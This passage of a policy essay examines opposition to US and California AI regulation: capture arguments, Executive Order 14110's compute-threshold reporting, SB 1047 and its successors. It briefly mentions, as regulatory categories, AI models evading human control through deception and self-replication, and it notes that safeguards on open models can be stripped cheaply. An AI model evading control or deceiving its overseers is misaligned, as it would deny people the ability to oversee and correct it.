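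In a later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of capture in 100 articles published around the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three global AI summits between 2023 and 2025. They found 249 cases that matched their 27 patterns of capture. One of the two most common kinds was a "narrative" of regulation as needless or excessive, including the claim that regulation stifles innovation. They therefore counted the standard argument for light-touch policy as a form of capture. But they did not test whether the argument is true, and some regulation does stifle innovation. The study is good evidence that the argument is widespread in coverage of the industry, but weaker evidence that it changed any law.

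In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested the narrower idea that companies might gain control over regulators by supplying so much technical information that officials come to rely on it. They collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal consultations related to AI and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and more law. The researchers found little support for the idea that comments alone give companies this kind of control. But private meetings leave no comparable record, and Wei's interviewees thought advocacy through meetings and social events was among the most important channels of influence.

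Opponents of regulation have commercial interests too. Mollman pointed out that venture capitalists may profit if the start-ups they own can challenge the leading companies. Meta gave its models away while its chief scientist defended open source, and Ng ran a fund that builds AI start-ups. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of capture accusations that seem to serve the accuser, and their examples include Andreessen, his firm and LeCun. A post titled *Reverse regulatory capture* uses that phrase to describe industry groups complaining of capture in order to avoid regulation.

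Their interests do not make Gurley or LeCun wrong about licensing, or Altman wrong about the danger. An advocate who discounts one side's arguments because of its financial interests must discount the other side's too.

### Testing without a gate

Altman had asked for testing and licensing together, but by 2026 a16z was willing to treat them separately. In *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, and Matt Perault, its head of AI policy, discussed what Congress might pass. McCune thought it was "relatively non-controversial" to make permanent CAISI, the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. Perault remarked that everyone seemed to like CAISI, although not everyone had liked the AI Safety Institute, as the office was called before June 2025.

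Both men still warned about capture, and they applied the warning to several proposals that their supporters would not describe as licensing.

| Proposal | Position of McCune and Perault |
|---|---|
| A permanent CAISI | Acceptable |
| Many government benchmarks, cheap enough for start-ups to use | Possibly workable |
| One official benchmark | Large companies might shape it |
| A minimum score before release | Licensing, because the government decides who may release a model |
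| Benchmarks written by the ten largest labs and approved by a regulator | A way for those labs to shut out start-ups |
| Voluntary certification that brings protection from lawsuits | Close to licensing, because a start-up without the certificate would be at a disadvantage |
| Published safety frameworks, as under SB 53 | A burden that companies with the most lawyers can best afford |

The table shows how the capture argument could outlast the dispute about testing. Stigler's theory is about control over market entry. CAISI gives established companies no power to keep a rival out when it measures a model's ability to break into computers and publishes the result. But if it sets a score that a model must reach before release, it controls entry, and the largest companies have a reason to influence the score. Perault said he would trust CAISI to produce a workable measure at present, but he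 worried that a small group of companies would come to shape it over time.

An advocate can therefore accept that models are dangerous enough for the government to test and still oppose licensing with the argument Gurley used in 2023. The advocate no longer needs to claim that risk warnings are insincere. The argument is even stronger without that claim, because a regulator facing a real danger has more power worth capturing.

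The objection to voluntary certification goes further than Stigler's examples, because nobody needs the certificate to enter the market. Perault conceded that "licensing" was probably not exactly the right word for such a scheme. If every rule that costs a small company relatively more than a large one counts as a step towards capture, very few rules made in advance will escape the objection.

Voluntary arrangements can also lead to regulatory capture. Tran and colleagues cite work by Yew and Judge showing that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that suit AI companies. Companies may prefer such standards if they can fail to meet them without consequences.

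Perault suggested that consumers could use benchmark results to decide which models they consider safe, and that the government could use them when buying AI. This helps buyers protect themselves but does much less for third parties. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients never chose the model, and the criminals may have picked it because it scored well on a hacking benchmark. A minimum safety standard could protect the patients, but it would also create the control over market entry that Stigler warned about. Whether the protection justifies that control depends on how likely and how large the harm is.

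## Opposition to compute-threshold reporting under the 2023 US executive order

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It assigned AI-related tasks to dozens of federal agencies, in areas from civil rights to health care. Opponents focused on section 4.2, which required developers of the largest models to report to the Commerce Department.

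Most of the light-touch advocates who spoke about Section 4.2 rejected it, although it did not require anyone to get approval before training or releasing a model. Someone who objected only to licences could therefore have accepted it.

### What companies had to report

The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that performs well at tasks that seriously threaten security, or could easily be modified to do so. It gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. The order therefore covered loss of control as well as misuse. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous uses.

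Companies that were developing such a model, or showed an intent to, had to tell Commerce about:

- training under way or planned, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, the trained parameters that a person needs to run it, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what they had done in response.

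NIST, the government's standards agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. Its thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department set its own.

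| What a company had to report | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Most models | More than $10^{26}$ operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than $10^{23}$ operations in training |
| Computing clusters in a single data centre | A theoretical maximum of $10^{20}$ operations per second, with fast links between machines |

A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold of $10^{20}$ operations per second would need about 12 days at its theoretical maximum to perform $10^{26}$ operations, the reporting threshold for models. At 40% of that maximum, it would need about a month.

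The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September (Federal Register, 2024). Every quarter, companies would notify the department of any training run above $10^{26}$ operations, or any large computing cluster, that they planned for the next six months. The department would then send questions, which companies would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop. Commerce left biological models to a separate survey.

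The department estimated that the rule would cover between zero and 15 companies, all with plenty of resources, and that complying would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. If 15 companies shared the work equally, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

### A worked example

Developers can estimate a model's training compute before they start:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

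Here $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens, the fragments of text the model is trained on. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

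$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

Meta's model, one of the largest open models of its day, used only 38% of the training compute that would have triggered reporting under the US order, though it was well above the EU AI Act's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the US threshold. The Commerce Department said in September 2024 that the US threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use".

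### A Korean War statute

Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies report, though Congress had passed it so that industry could supply the military. Opponents called this an abuse of emergency powers. They argued this most fully at a House subcommittee hearing in March 2024, recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Three of the four witnesses came from light-touch think tanks: Adam Thierer of R Street, Jennifer Huddleston of Cato and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute. The fourth, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, defended the order.

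Chilson argued that the Defense Production Act exists to prevent shortages, and America had no shortage of AI. He added that reports would not increase production, and that a president could not use the Act to get ahead of Congress, which was considering 28 AI bills. When a congressman asked what goods the order directed companies to produce, Chilson answered that it was documents full of sensitive information. Twenty state attorneys general had already written to the Commerce Department to object to this use of the Act. A Mercatus Center brief compared the order with the Act's text and past uses, and concluded that Biden had no authority for some of the order's provisions.

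The Commerce Department replied in the Federal Register that the Defense Production Act also lets the president collect information to study whether industry can support national defence. It argued that the armed forces cannot rely on a model that fails unpredictably or that an enemy can manipulate, and that the government therefore needs to know how companies test and secure their models.

Commerce was already using the Act to survey important industries for the armed forces, NASA and other agencies, although Thierer had told the hearing that he was not aware of anyone using it to extract information from companies. Most of those surveys asked about matters such as employment, finances and production. A standing duty to report a model's dangerous abilities goes well beyond that, so the opponents had a reasonable case that Biden had stretched the law. Chilson's warning that the order offered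 "no limiting principle" is hard to dismiss, because a president could claim that the military might need almost any new technology.

Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, defended the order on other grounds. He said Congress had passed only 31 laws that session, half of them to name post offices, and that the president had to act because Congress would not. That is a good argument for Congress to pass a law, but Congress's inaction does not give a president new powers.

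The objection to the order's statutory basis is also separate from whether reporting is useful, so anyone who held only that objection should have accepted the same reporting requirement if Congress had enacted it.

### A line drawn in operations

a16z co-founder Ben Horowitz argued that the compute threshold was too difficult to enforce, according to Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024). Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, also objected to compute thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank.

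Enforcement is probably the smaller problem. A company has to reserve chips before a large training run, so it knows roughly how many operations the run will use. The order also required companies to report large computing clusters, so officials could check whether a company's reports were plausible for the hardware it had.

The threshold's worse weakness is that training becomes more efficient. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year. A model that took $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations in 2024 would take $6 \times 10^{25}$ in 2025. Its developer would no longer have to report it, although the model would be just as dangerous.

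The order told Commerce to update the thresholds regularly. Commerce expected more companies to exceed them over time and said that updates might limit how many did. But no single threshold can restrict the reporting duty to a few rich companies and also catch every model with a given ability, because the first goal requires raising the threshold and the second requires lowering it as efficiency improves.

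Compute still works as a first filter. It is easy to calculate, developers know it before they train, and a threshold exempts start-ups without anyone having to decide which of them are dangerous. Red-team results are better evidence of danger, and companies above the threshold had to report those too. The efficiency objection is therefore strong against a law that treats $10^{26}$ as the point where danger begins, but much weaker against one that uses it to decide which companies must report. A compute filter would still miss a dangerous model that a small company trained cheaply.

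Chilson raised a different problem, that companies might deliberately stay below the threshold to avoid reporting. Few would give up a better model to save 333 hours of paperwork, but more might if they expected the reports to leak or the requirements to become more burdensome. He also agreed with a congressman that developers could move overseas, but Commerce later wrote its rule to cover the foreign branches of American companies, so opening an office abroad would not be enough to avoid reporting.

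The Commerce Department's definition of training caused more practical trouble. It covered any process by which a model learns from data, including later fine-tuning, but left unclear whether a company that trains a model in several stages must add up the compute from each. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) asked for an explicit list of activities that companies would not have to report.

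### What the government would learn

Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability hearing, said companies would have to share the "crown jewel secrets" of the most powerful AI systems. Hackers had broken into the commerce secretary's email account the year before. Mace also cited John Villasenor, a fellow at Brookings, who had warned that the reports would give a foreign adversary a target list. When she asked whether Commerce could keep the data from China, Thierer and Chilson said no and Turner Lee said yes.

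The Commerce Department promised to treat the reports as confidential. The Defense Production Act bars officials from disclosing such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. The law therefore keeps competitors from getting a company's report by requesting it, but it doesn't protect the report from being stolen by hackers.

The text of the order is a better answer to Mace. It required companies to report who held a model's weights and how the weights were protected, but not to hand over the weights. Someone who stole the reports could not run the model, but they would have the locations of the largest clusters and a description of each company's defences, so Villasenor's warning still applies to that information.

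Thierer and Chilson also feared that officials would use test results to pressure companies over their models' outputs. This fear had some basis, because the order's definition of red-teaming included tests for "harmful or discriminatory outputs". However, the tests it listed for immediate reporting were mostly about weapons, hacking and self-replication. Turner Lee replied that the opponents were confusing surveillance with accountability.

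### Open models and the fear of licensing

Within days of the order, a16z sent Biden a letter of protest. Its signatories included Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Tobi Lütke of Shopify, the Press Herald reported. One complaint, as McNamara (2023) summarised it in *Open Source AI*, was that the order's broad definitions threatened open-source AI. Martin Casado, a general partner at a16z, told reporters that having to report to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. Horowitz later called parts of the order, including its approach to open source, "stunningly obviously regulatory capture".

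The order did not restrict the open release of models. It directed the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, to study the risks and benefits of open models and recommend what to do. *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, by the researchers Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani, called the order "good news on paper". The threshold was also high enough to exclude Llama 3.1 405B, as the calculation above shows.

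The reporting duty suits closed models better, because Meta cannot say who holds the weights of a model it has published. The NTIA's request for public comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, described how malicious actors might misuse models with freely available weights. In July 2024, the agency advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them for the time being, so the study did not lead to the limits a16z had feared.

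Many opponents expected reporting to lead to licensing. Huddleston told the House hearing that the order moved America from a permissionless approach towards a "permissioned" one, and described it as requiring companies to submit to government-run red-teaming. Section 4.2 required companies to report test results but did not provide for officials to run the tests. NetChoice (2024), a trade association for online businesses, wrote that the country did not need an "FDA for AI", citing an article by Thierer, Huddleston and a colleague. NetChoice was commenting on a companion rule that would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

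Defenders could point out that the rule required developers to inform the government, not to get its permission. *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from Encode Justice, a youth movement for safe AI, supported the Commerce rule as a clear way to carry out the order. But the opponents' fear of licensing had some basis in a later section of the order, which told the Department of Homeland Security to study CBRN risks and recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of models. Officials could have used the reports to design a licensing system or to decide that none was necessary.

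### Revocation in January 2025

The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order. In December, Fortune (2024) reported that Trump planned to scale it back and that Casado was "cautiously optimistic". Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Commerce had not yet finalized its reporting rule.

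Casado's firm maintained its view afterwards. In *The State of American AI Policy*, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) listed "executive orders that chilled innovation" among the mistakes that Washington had since corrected, and complained that people had wrongly equated open source with nuclear risk.

The Trump administration left open the possibility of reporting requirements. The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025), issued in December, told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws. The commission was to consult the special adviser for AI, then David Sacks. The prospect of overriding state laws gave opponents of state regulation a reason to accept a kind of requirement that many of them had opposed in 2024.

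### The legal basis or the reporting itself

Trade associations mostly asked for a lighter reporting requirement. The think-tank witnesses and the investors objected to compulsory reporting itself and to its legal basis.

| Who | Objection to the reporting | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Thierer | Security risks; pressure on speech | Flexible standards and preemption of state laws |
| Chilson | Companies might limit their own growth to avoid it | Oversight by Congress, and perhaps correction by Congress or the courts |
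| Huddleston | Developers would feel they had to seek permission | A light-touch approach, with Congress in charge |
| Casado | Higher costs; harm to open source | No onerous rules on start-ups |
| Americans for Prosperity Foundation | Burden; exposure of business secrets | Withdrawal of the reporting requirements |
| US Chamber of Commerce | Quarterly reports not justified | Annual reports |
| SIIA | Quarterly reports too burdensome | A balance between security and what industry can manage |
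| CCIA | Repeat reports too detailed; terms unclear | A simple confirmation when nothing had changed |

Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market group, attacked both the use of the Defense Production Act and the burden of the reports in the same statement. By contrast, SIIA (2024), a software trade association, supported the order's aims and accepted that Commerce was a suitable agency to collect the reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) also did not rule out a reporting duty. These comments are weak evidence of enthusiasm, because lobbyists often ask for a milder version of a rule they would prefer not to have.

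The hearing testimony is also ambiguous. Mace asked whether developers should have to give the government all their test results and data, "even those concerning politics or religion". Thierer and Chilson said no, and Huddleston called the idea highly concerning. The order required less than that, so a witness could give those answers and still accept a duty to report tests on biological weapons. But none of the three proposed such a duty, and compulsory reporting was not among the four things Thierer said he wanted from Congress. He also complained that the order treated AI services as "guilty until proven innocent", an objection that applies to rules made in advance under any statute.

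Support for a law requiring developers to report their test results would therefore be a good measure of whether these opponents had changed their positions. Supporting it would be a significant change for Chilson or Casado and a small one for the Chamber of Commerce. Supporting voluntary tests would be a much smaller change for any of them, because their objections in 2023 and 2024 were to mandatory requirements.

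Their opposition is weak evidence of how dangerous they thought AI was. Chilson told the hearing that AI raised national-security concerns, though his example was the rivalry with China. The exception was Andrew Ng, who told reporters in November 2023 that he had a hard time seeing how humanity could go extinct, and that such fears gave governments cover for regulation.

In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, Ng later welcomed a White House order on frontier models, saying it promoted AI while taking account of security. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order Trump signed in June 2026 explicitly prohibits licensing and mandatory clearance before release. A critic of Biden's order could support Trump's without dropping any objection he made in 2023.

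## California's SB 1047 and its narrower successors

Biden's order required AI developers to report their safety test results to the government. SB 1047 would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and the state's attorney general could have sued them if they did.

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis (2024) lists three co-sponsors, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the nonprofit that published the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk. The bill's findings mention weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but not extinction.

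### What the bill required

The February text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, and to any model likely to perform about as well. Before training such a model, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". That meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. A capability was hazardous if it could help cause one of several listed disasters that would be significantly harder to cause without the model.

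A developer that made the determination had to certify it, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but had to write a safety plan, guard the model against theft and be able to shut it down.

The text that the legislature passed in August, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), dropped the determination and gave all developers of covered models the same duties. A model now had to exceed 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. The bill also applied to anyone who fine-tuned such a model, meaning trained it further, with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", which it defined as:

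- mass casualties from a CBRN weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same amount of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable severity.

The third item covers loss of control. The definition left out harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

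Before training, a developer had to secure the model, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety plan describing its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. It had to publish the plan, though it could black out trade secrets and security details. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year. The developer had to report any safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours.

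The developer assessed its own model, and a court might later decide that it had done so badly. This was not licensing, because no official had to approve a model.

The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, that meant $10 million and then $30 million. The attorney general could collect a penalty only if the violation had hurt someone, damaged or stolen property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) describes the condition as a critical harm that had happened or was imminent, but the bill required less than that, and a single death was enough. The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction without showing that anyone had been harmed.

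Wiener made the last major changes to the bill on 15 August. They included removing the perjury penalty, setting a new legal standard and eliminating the Frontier Model Division. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, and the Los Angeles Times (2024) independently reported these three.

| What the August amendments removed | What replaced it |
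|---|---|
| The Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, overseen by a nine-member board |
| Penalty of perjury for false certificates | Existing law on false documents |
| A duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety | A duty to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases |
| Civil penalties for violations that harmed nobody | Penalties only after harm or an imminent threat |
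| Shutdown and deletion of a model as named remedies | Injunctions on the terms of existing California law |
| A duty to specify tests before training | A duty to record tests before release |
| Uniform public prices for models and cloud computing | Nothing |

Brookings considers the limit on penalties, which Anthropic had requested, the most significant amendment and a large loss of protection. The amendments also required companies to publish their safety plans and audit reports, and required auditors to follow binding rules.

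### The campaign against it

Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed the bill by its first committee hearing in April. Investors joined the opposition later. The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, and in June Midha, a general partner at a16z, said in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024) that founders and investors felt "blindsided". ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports that a16z and Y Combinator each published an open letter, and that more than 140 technology companies signed Y Combinator's. Wiener answered both firms on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is". On 2 August a16z's chief legal officer sent him a 14-page reply (a16z, 2024).

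The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, a joint letter from free-market think tanks, asked Wiener to change the bill substantially or withdraw it. The signers included Adam Thierer, Neil Chilson and the Center for Data Innovation's Daniel Castro, according to the copy published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024). Andrew Ng and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li also publicly opposed the bill. Dean Ball, then a fellow at the Mercatus Center, had attacked it in his newsletter within days of its introduction.

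### Prison, start-ups and open models

Y Combinator's letter claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Wiener called this "categorically false", and he was right. As Brookings points out, a person commits perjury in California only if they state as true something they know is false, so an honest mistake about a model would not qualify. By March, the bill also treated developers that made a good-faith error as compliant if they reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until they met the other requirements.

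In its August letter, a16z argued more narrowly that an officer would have to swear to the size of possible harms and the likelihood that the safety plan would fail, which nobody knows precisely. The firm expected lawyers to tell companies to list every conceivable danger, making the certificates useless. That seems quite likely, but the problem would have been bad paperwork, since a prosecutor would still have had to prove that the officer knowingly lied. The perjury penalty, the last basis for claims that the bill could send people to prison, was removed two weeks later.

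Among start-ups, SB 1047 covered only the richest. a16z wrote that many start-ups had raised well over $100 million, but the bill's threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model, not to a company's funds. A newly trained model also had to exceed 10²⁶ operations to be covered. a16z mistakenly used the threshold of 3 × 10²⁵, which applied only to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered, and wrote that at least three existing models exceeded it, including Llama 3.1 405B. Llama 3.1 405B used less than 40% of the 10²⁶ operations required.

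a16z also complained that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". The version it was reading did lack a dollar minimum for fine-tuning. But if 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10²⁵ cost about $30 million, which is not a sum that a small company spends by accident. The August amendments added the $10 million minimum, and no agency could change it.

The bill's opponents contradicted each other about how more efficient training would affect its coverage. Midha predicted that it would bring many more models under the bill. That was a fair reading of the February text, which also applied to cheaper models that performed as well as the expensive ones. By June the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so greater efficiency would exempt some models. The think tanks saw this and complained that a rival could train a model six months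 later and "be subject to no regulation at all". Their objection is better, though it implies that the bill covered too little.

Li argued that the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI, since nobody can switch off a model that strangers have downloaded. The June text limited the requirement to copies "controlled by a developer" but did not repeat those words for the original model, so a16z could fairly object to the drafting. The August text fixed this and would have required developers to be able to shut down only what they still controlled.

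The duty of reasonable care remained, and it covered modified copies of a model as well as the original. Brookings notes that committed people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A company that released a model able to help build a biological weapon would therefore have struggled to argue in court that its safeguards were enough. The bill also voided any contract term that waived liability for violations, and open-source licences normally disclaim liability. Developers could still have released harmless models openly, but probably not dangerous ones, which supporters would say was the bill's purpose.

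The coalition letter was more careful here than Li. It acknowledged that the bill did not ban any existing open model, but predicted a gradual "phasing out" of open-source AI near the frontier. The accuracy of that prediction depends on how soon frontier models become dangerous, which the letter did not discuss. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which build or host open software and models, supported responsible development and asked for changes to protect open source.

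The coalition was less careful when it claimed that developers would have to guarantee, before training, that nobody could misuse their models. The provision it cited exempted developers from most of the bill's duties if they could show in advance that a model was safe. Developers that could not show this could still train the model with safeguards. The bill then required them to provide "reasonable assurance", which under its definition "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

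### Which opponents denied the risk

Midha called the legislature's worries "entirely non-existent concerns" and compared the idea of a model going rogue to the *Terminator* films. But he also said that AI might let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, and he wanted the government to spend more on defensive AI. He therefore dismissed loss of control but accepted that misuse was a risk. He wanted "zero liability at the model layer", which would free developers from liability for either kind of harm.

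In a letter six weeks later, his own firm argued that the bill would add little because federal law already punishes people who make biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks. It did not call the danger imaginary. But the firm overlooked the difference between the attacker and the company whose model the attacker uses. A long prison sentence does not deter someone who expects to die in the attack, and it gives the developer no reason to test its model.

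The letter made a stronger case that the bill did more than restate existing negligence law. Contracts often protect software companies from their customers' claims, and the bill added audits, published plans and penalties. But victims of a cyberattack usually have no contract with the model's developer, so the protection a16z described would not apply to them.

Ng and Ball objected to any regulation of models. Ng compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and concluded that the law should regulate applications instead. That approach works well for a bank that uses AI to decide on loans, because regulators know the bank and how it uses AI, but it works badly against a terrorist, who won't report the use to them. Developers can at least find out beforehand what a terrorist could do with a model.

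| Opponent | View of catastrophic risk | Main objection to the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Midha | Loss of control is science fiction; misuse is real | Liability for developers |
| a16z's letter | Does not deny it | A state law that burdens start-ups and open models |
| Ng | Had doubted extinction in 2023 | Rules for models instead of uses |
| Thierer, Chilson and the coalition | Say they share the goal of responsible development | Precaution, liability and the thresholds |
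| OpenAI | Accepts it | Congress, not a state, should act |
| House Science Committee Democrats | AI safety is an unsolved technical problem | The tests and standards do not exist yet |

The Democrats' position is the hardest to fit into a simple account of the opposition. In a letter to the speaker of the state Assembly, the House Science Committee Democrats said that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations behind the bill were "significantly underdeveloped". A supporter could reply that the bill let developers choose their own tests for this reason, but auditors would then have had little to measure developers against, as a16z also complained.

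### The supporters and the companies

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill. Its supporters argued that the leading companies had already promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, but might abandon those promises under competition if there was no penalty for breaking them. Brookings added that developers already owed the public reasonable care under ordinary negligence law, so the bill mostly spelled out what that meant for frontier models. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the bill would make a large difference to safety. The best answer is that the bill would tell companies their duties before they released a model, instead of leaving a court to work them out after people had died.

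Anthropic initially objected to letting the state punish companies before any harm occurred. After the August amendments, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", as The Verge's *California legislature passes sweeping AI safety bill* reports. Anthropic argued that tying safety plans to liability would push companies to deal with foreseeable risks early, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). The company still disliked the state's new power to set binding rules for auditors.

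OpenAI opposed the bill because it wanted federal rules instead, and Meta objected to the risk it saw for its open models. Elon Musk wrote in late August that California should probably pass the bill, though he called it a tough decision. His company xAI was building models large enough for the bill to cover, so his support is hard to explain as an attempt to burden only his competitors. Transformer notes that no large technology company publicly supported SB 1047.

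### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended text the next day. Senator Scott Wiener's office reported the Assembly vote that day as 49–15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. Kris Yotam's wiki gives the final figures as 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

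Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his veto message (Newsom 2024), he rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve" and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also thought a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. He therefore disagreed both with opponents who denied the risk and with those who thought states should not regulate AI.

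Governor Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought might give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether anyone used it in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

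Newsom was right about small models. Biden's order had set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained on biological data, and SB 1047 had no equivalent. But that was a reason to add one, which would have broadened the bill. His point about high-risk settings has the same weakness as Ng's motor analogy. A model that can explain how to make a nerve agent is dangerous wherever someone runs it, even in an app that mostly writes emails. Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar criticism in his newsletter, thezvi, arguing that once someone has built an unsafe system, nobody can enforce rules about its use on the users or on the system itself.

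According to Legal Dive, Wiener said that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". But Biden's reporting requirement was still in force and would remain so for another four months.

### What the successors kept

Newsom asked three experts to advise on a replacement: Li, the Berkeley dean Jennifer Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. Their working group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out in June 2025. It took no position on any particular bill, but recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, that outsiders evaluate models, and that governments protect whistleblowers and collect reports of incidents. It also warned that some harms might be irreversible, and found that evidence about CBRN weapons and loss of control had grown since its March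 draft.

Li, one of the best-known opponents of SB 1047, later supported advance disclosure rules aimed at catastrophic harm. This was not a reversal, because Li had objected to the bill's burden on coders and open models, not to all regulation.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed the report closely, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

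| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model | Yes | No | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No |
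| Annual outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10%, then 30%, of computing cost | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 1047's successors still address catastrophic risks but drop most of the duties to prevent them. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The causes it lists include a model evading its developer's control. California can fine a company for breaking its own published plan, but the company can write a plan that requires little of it.

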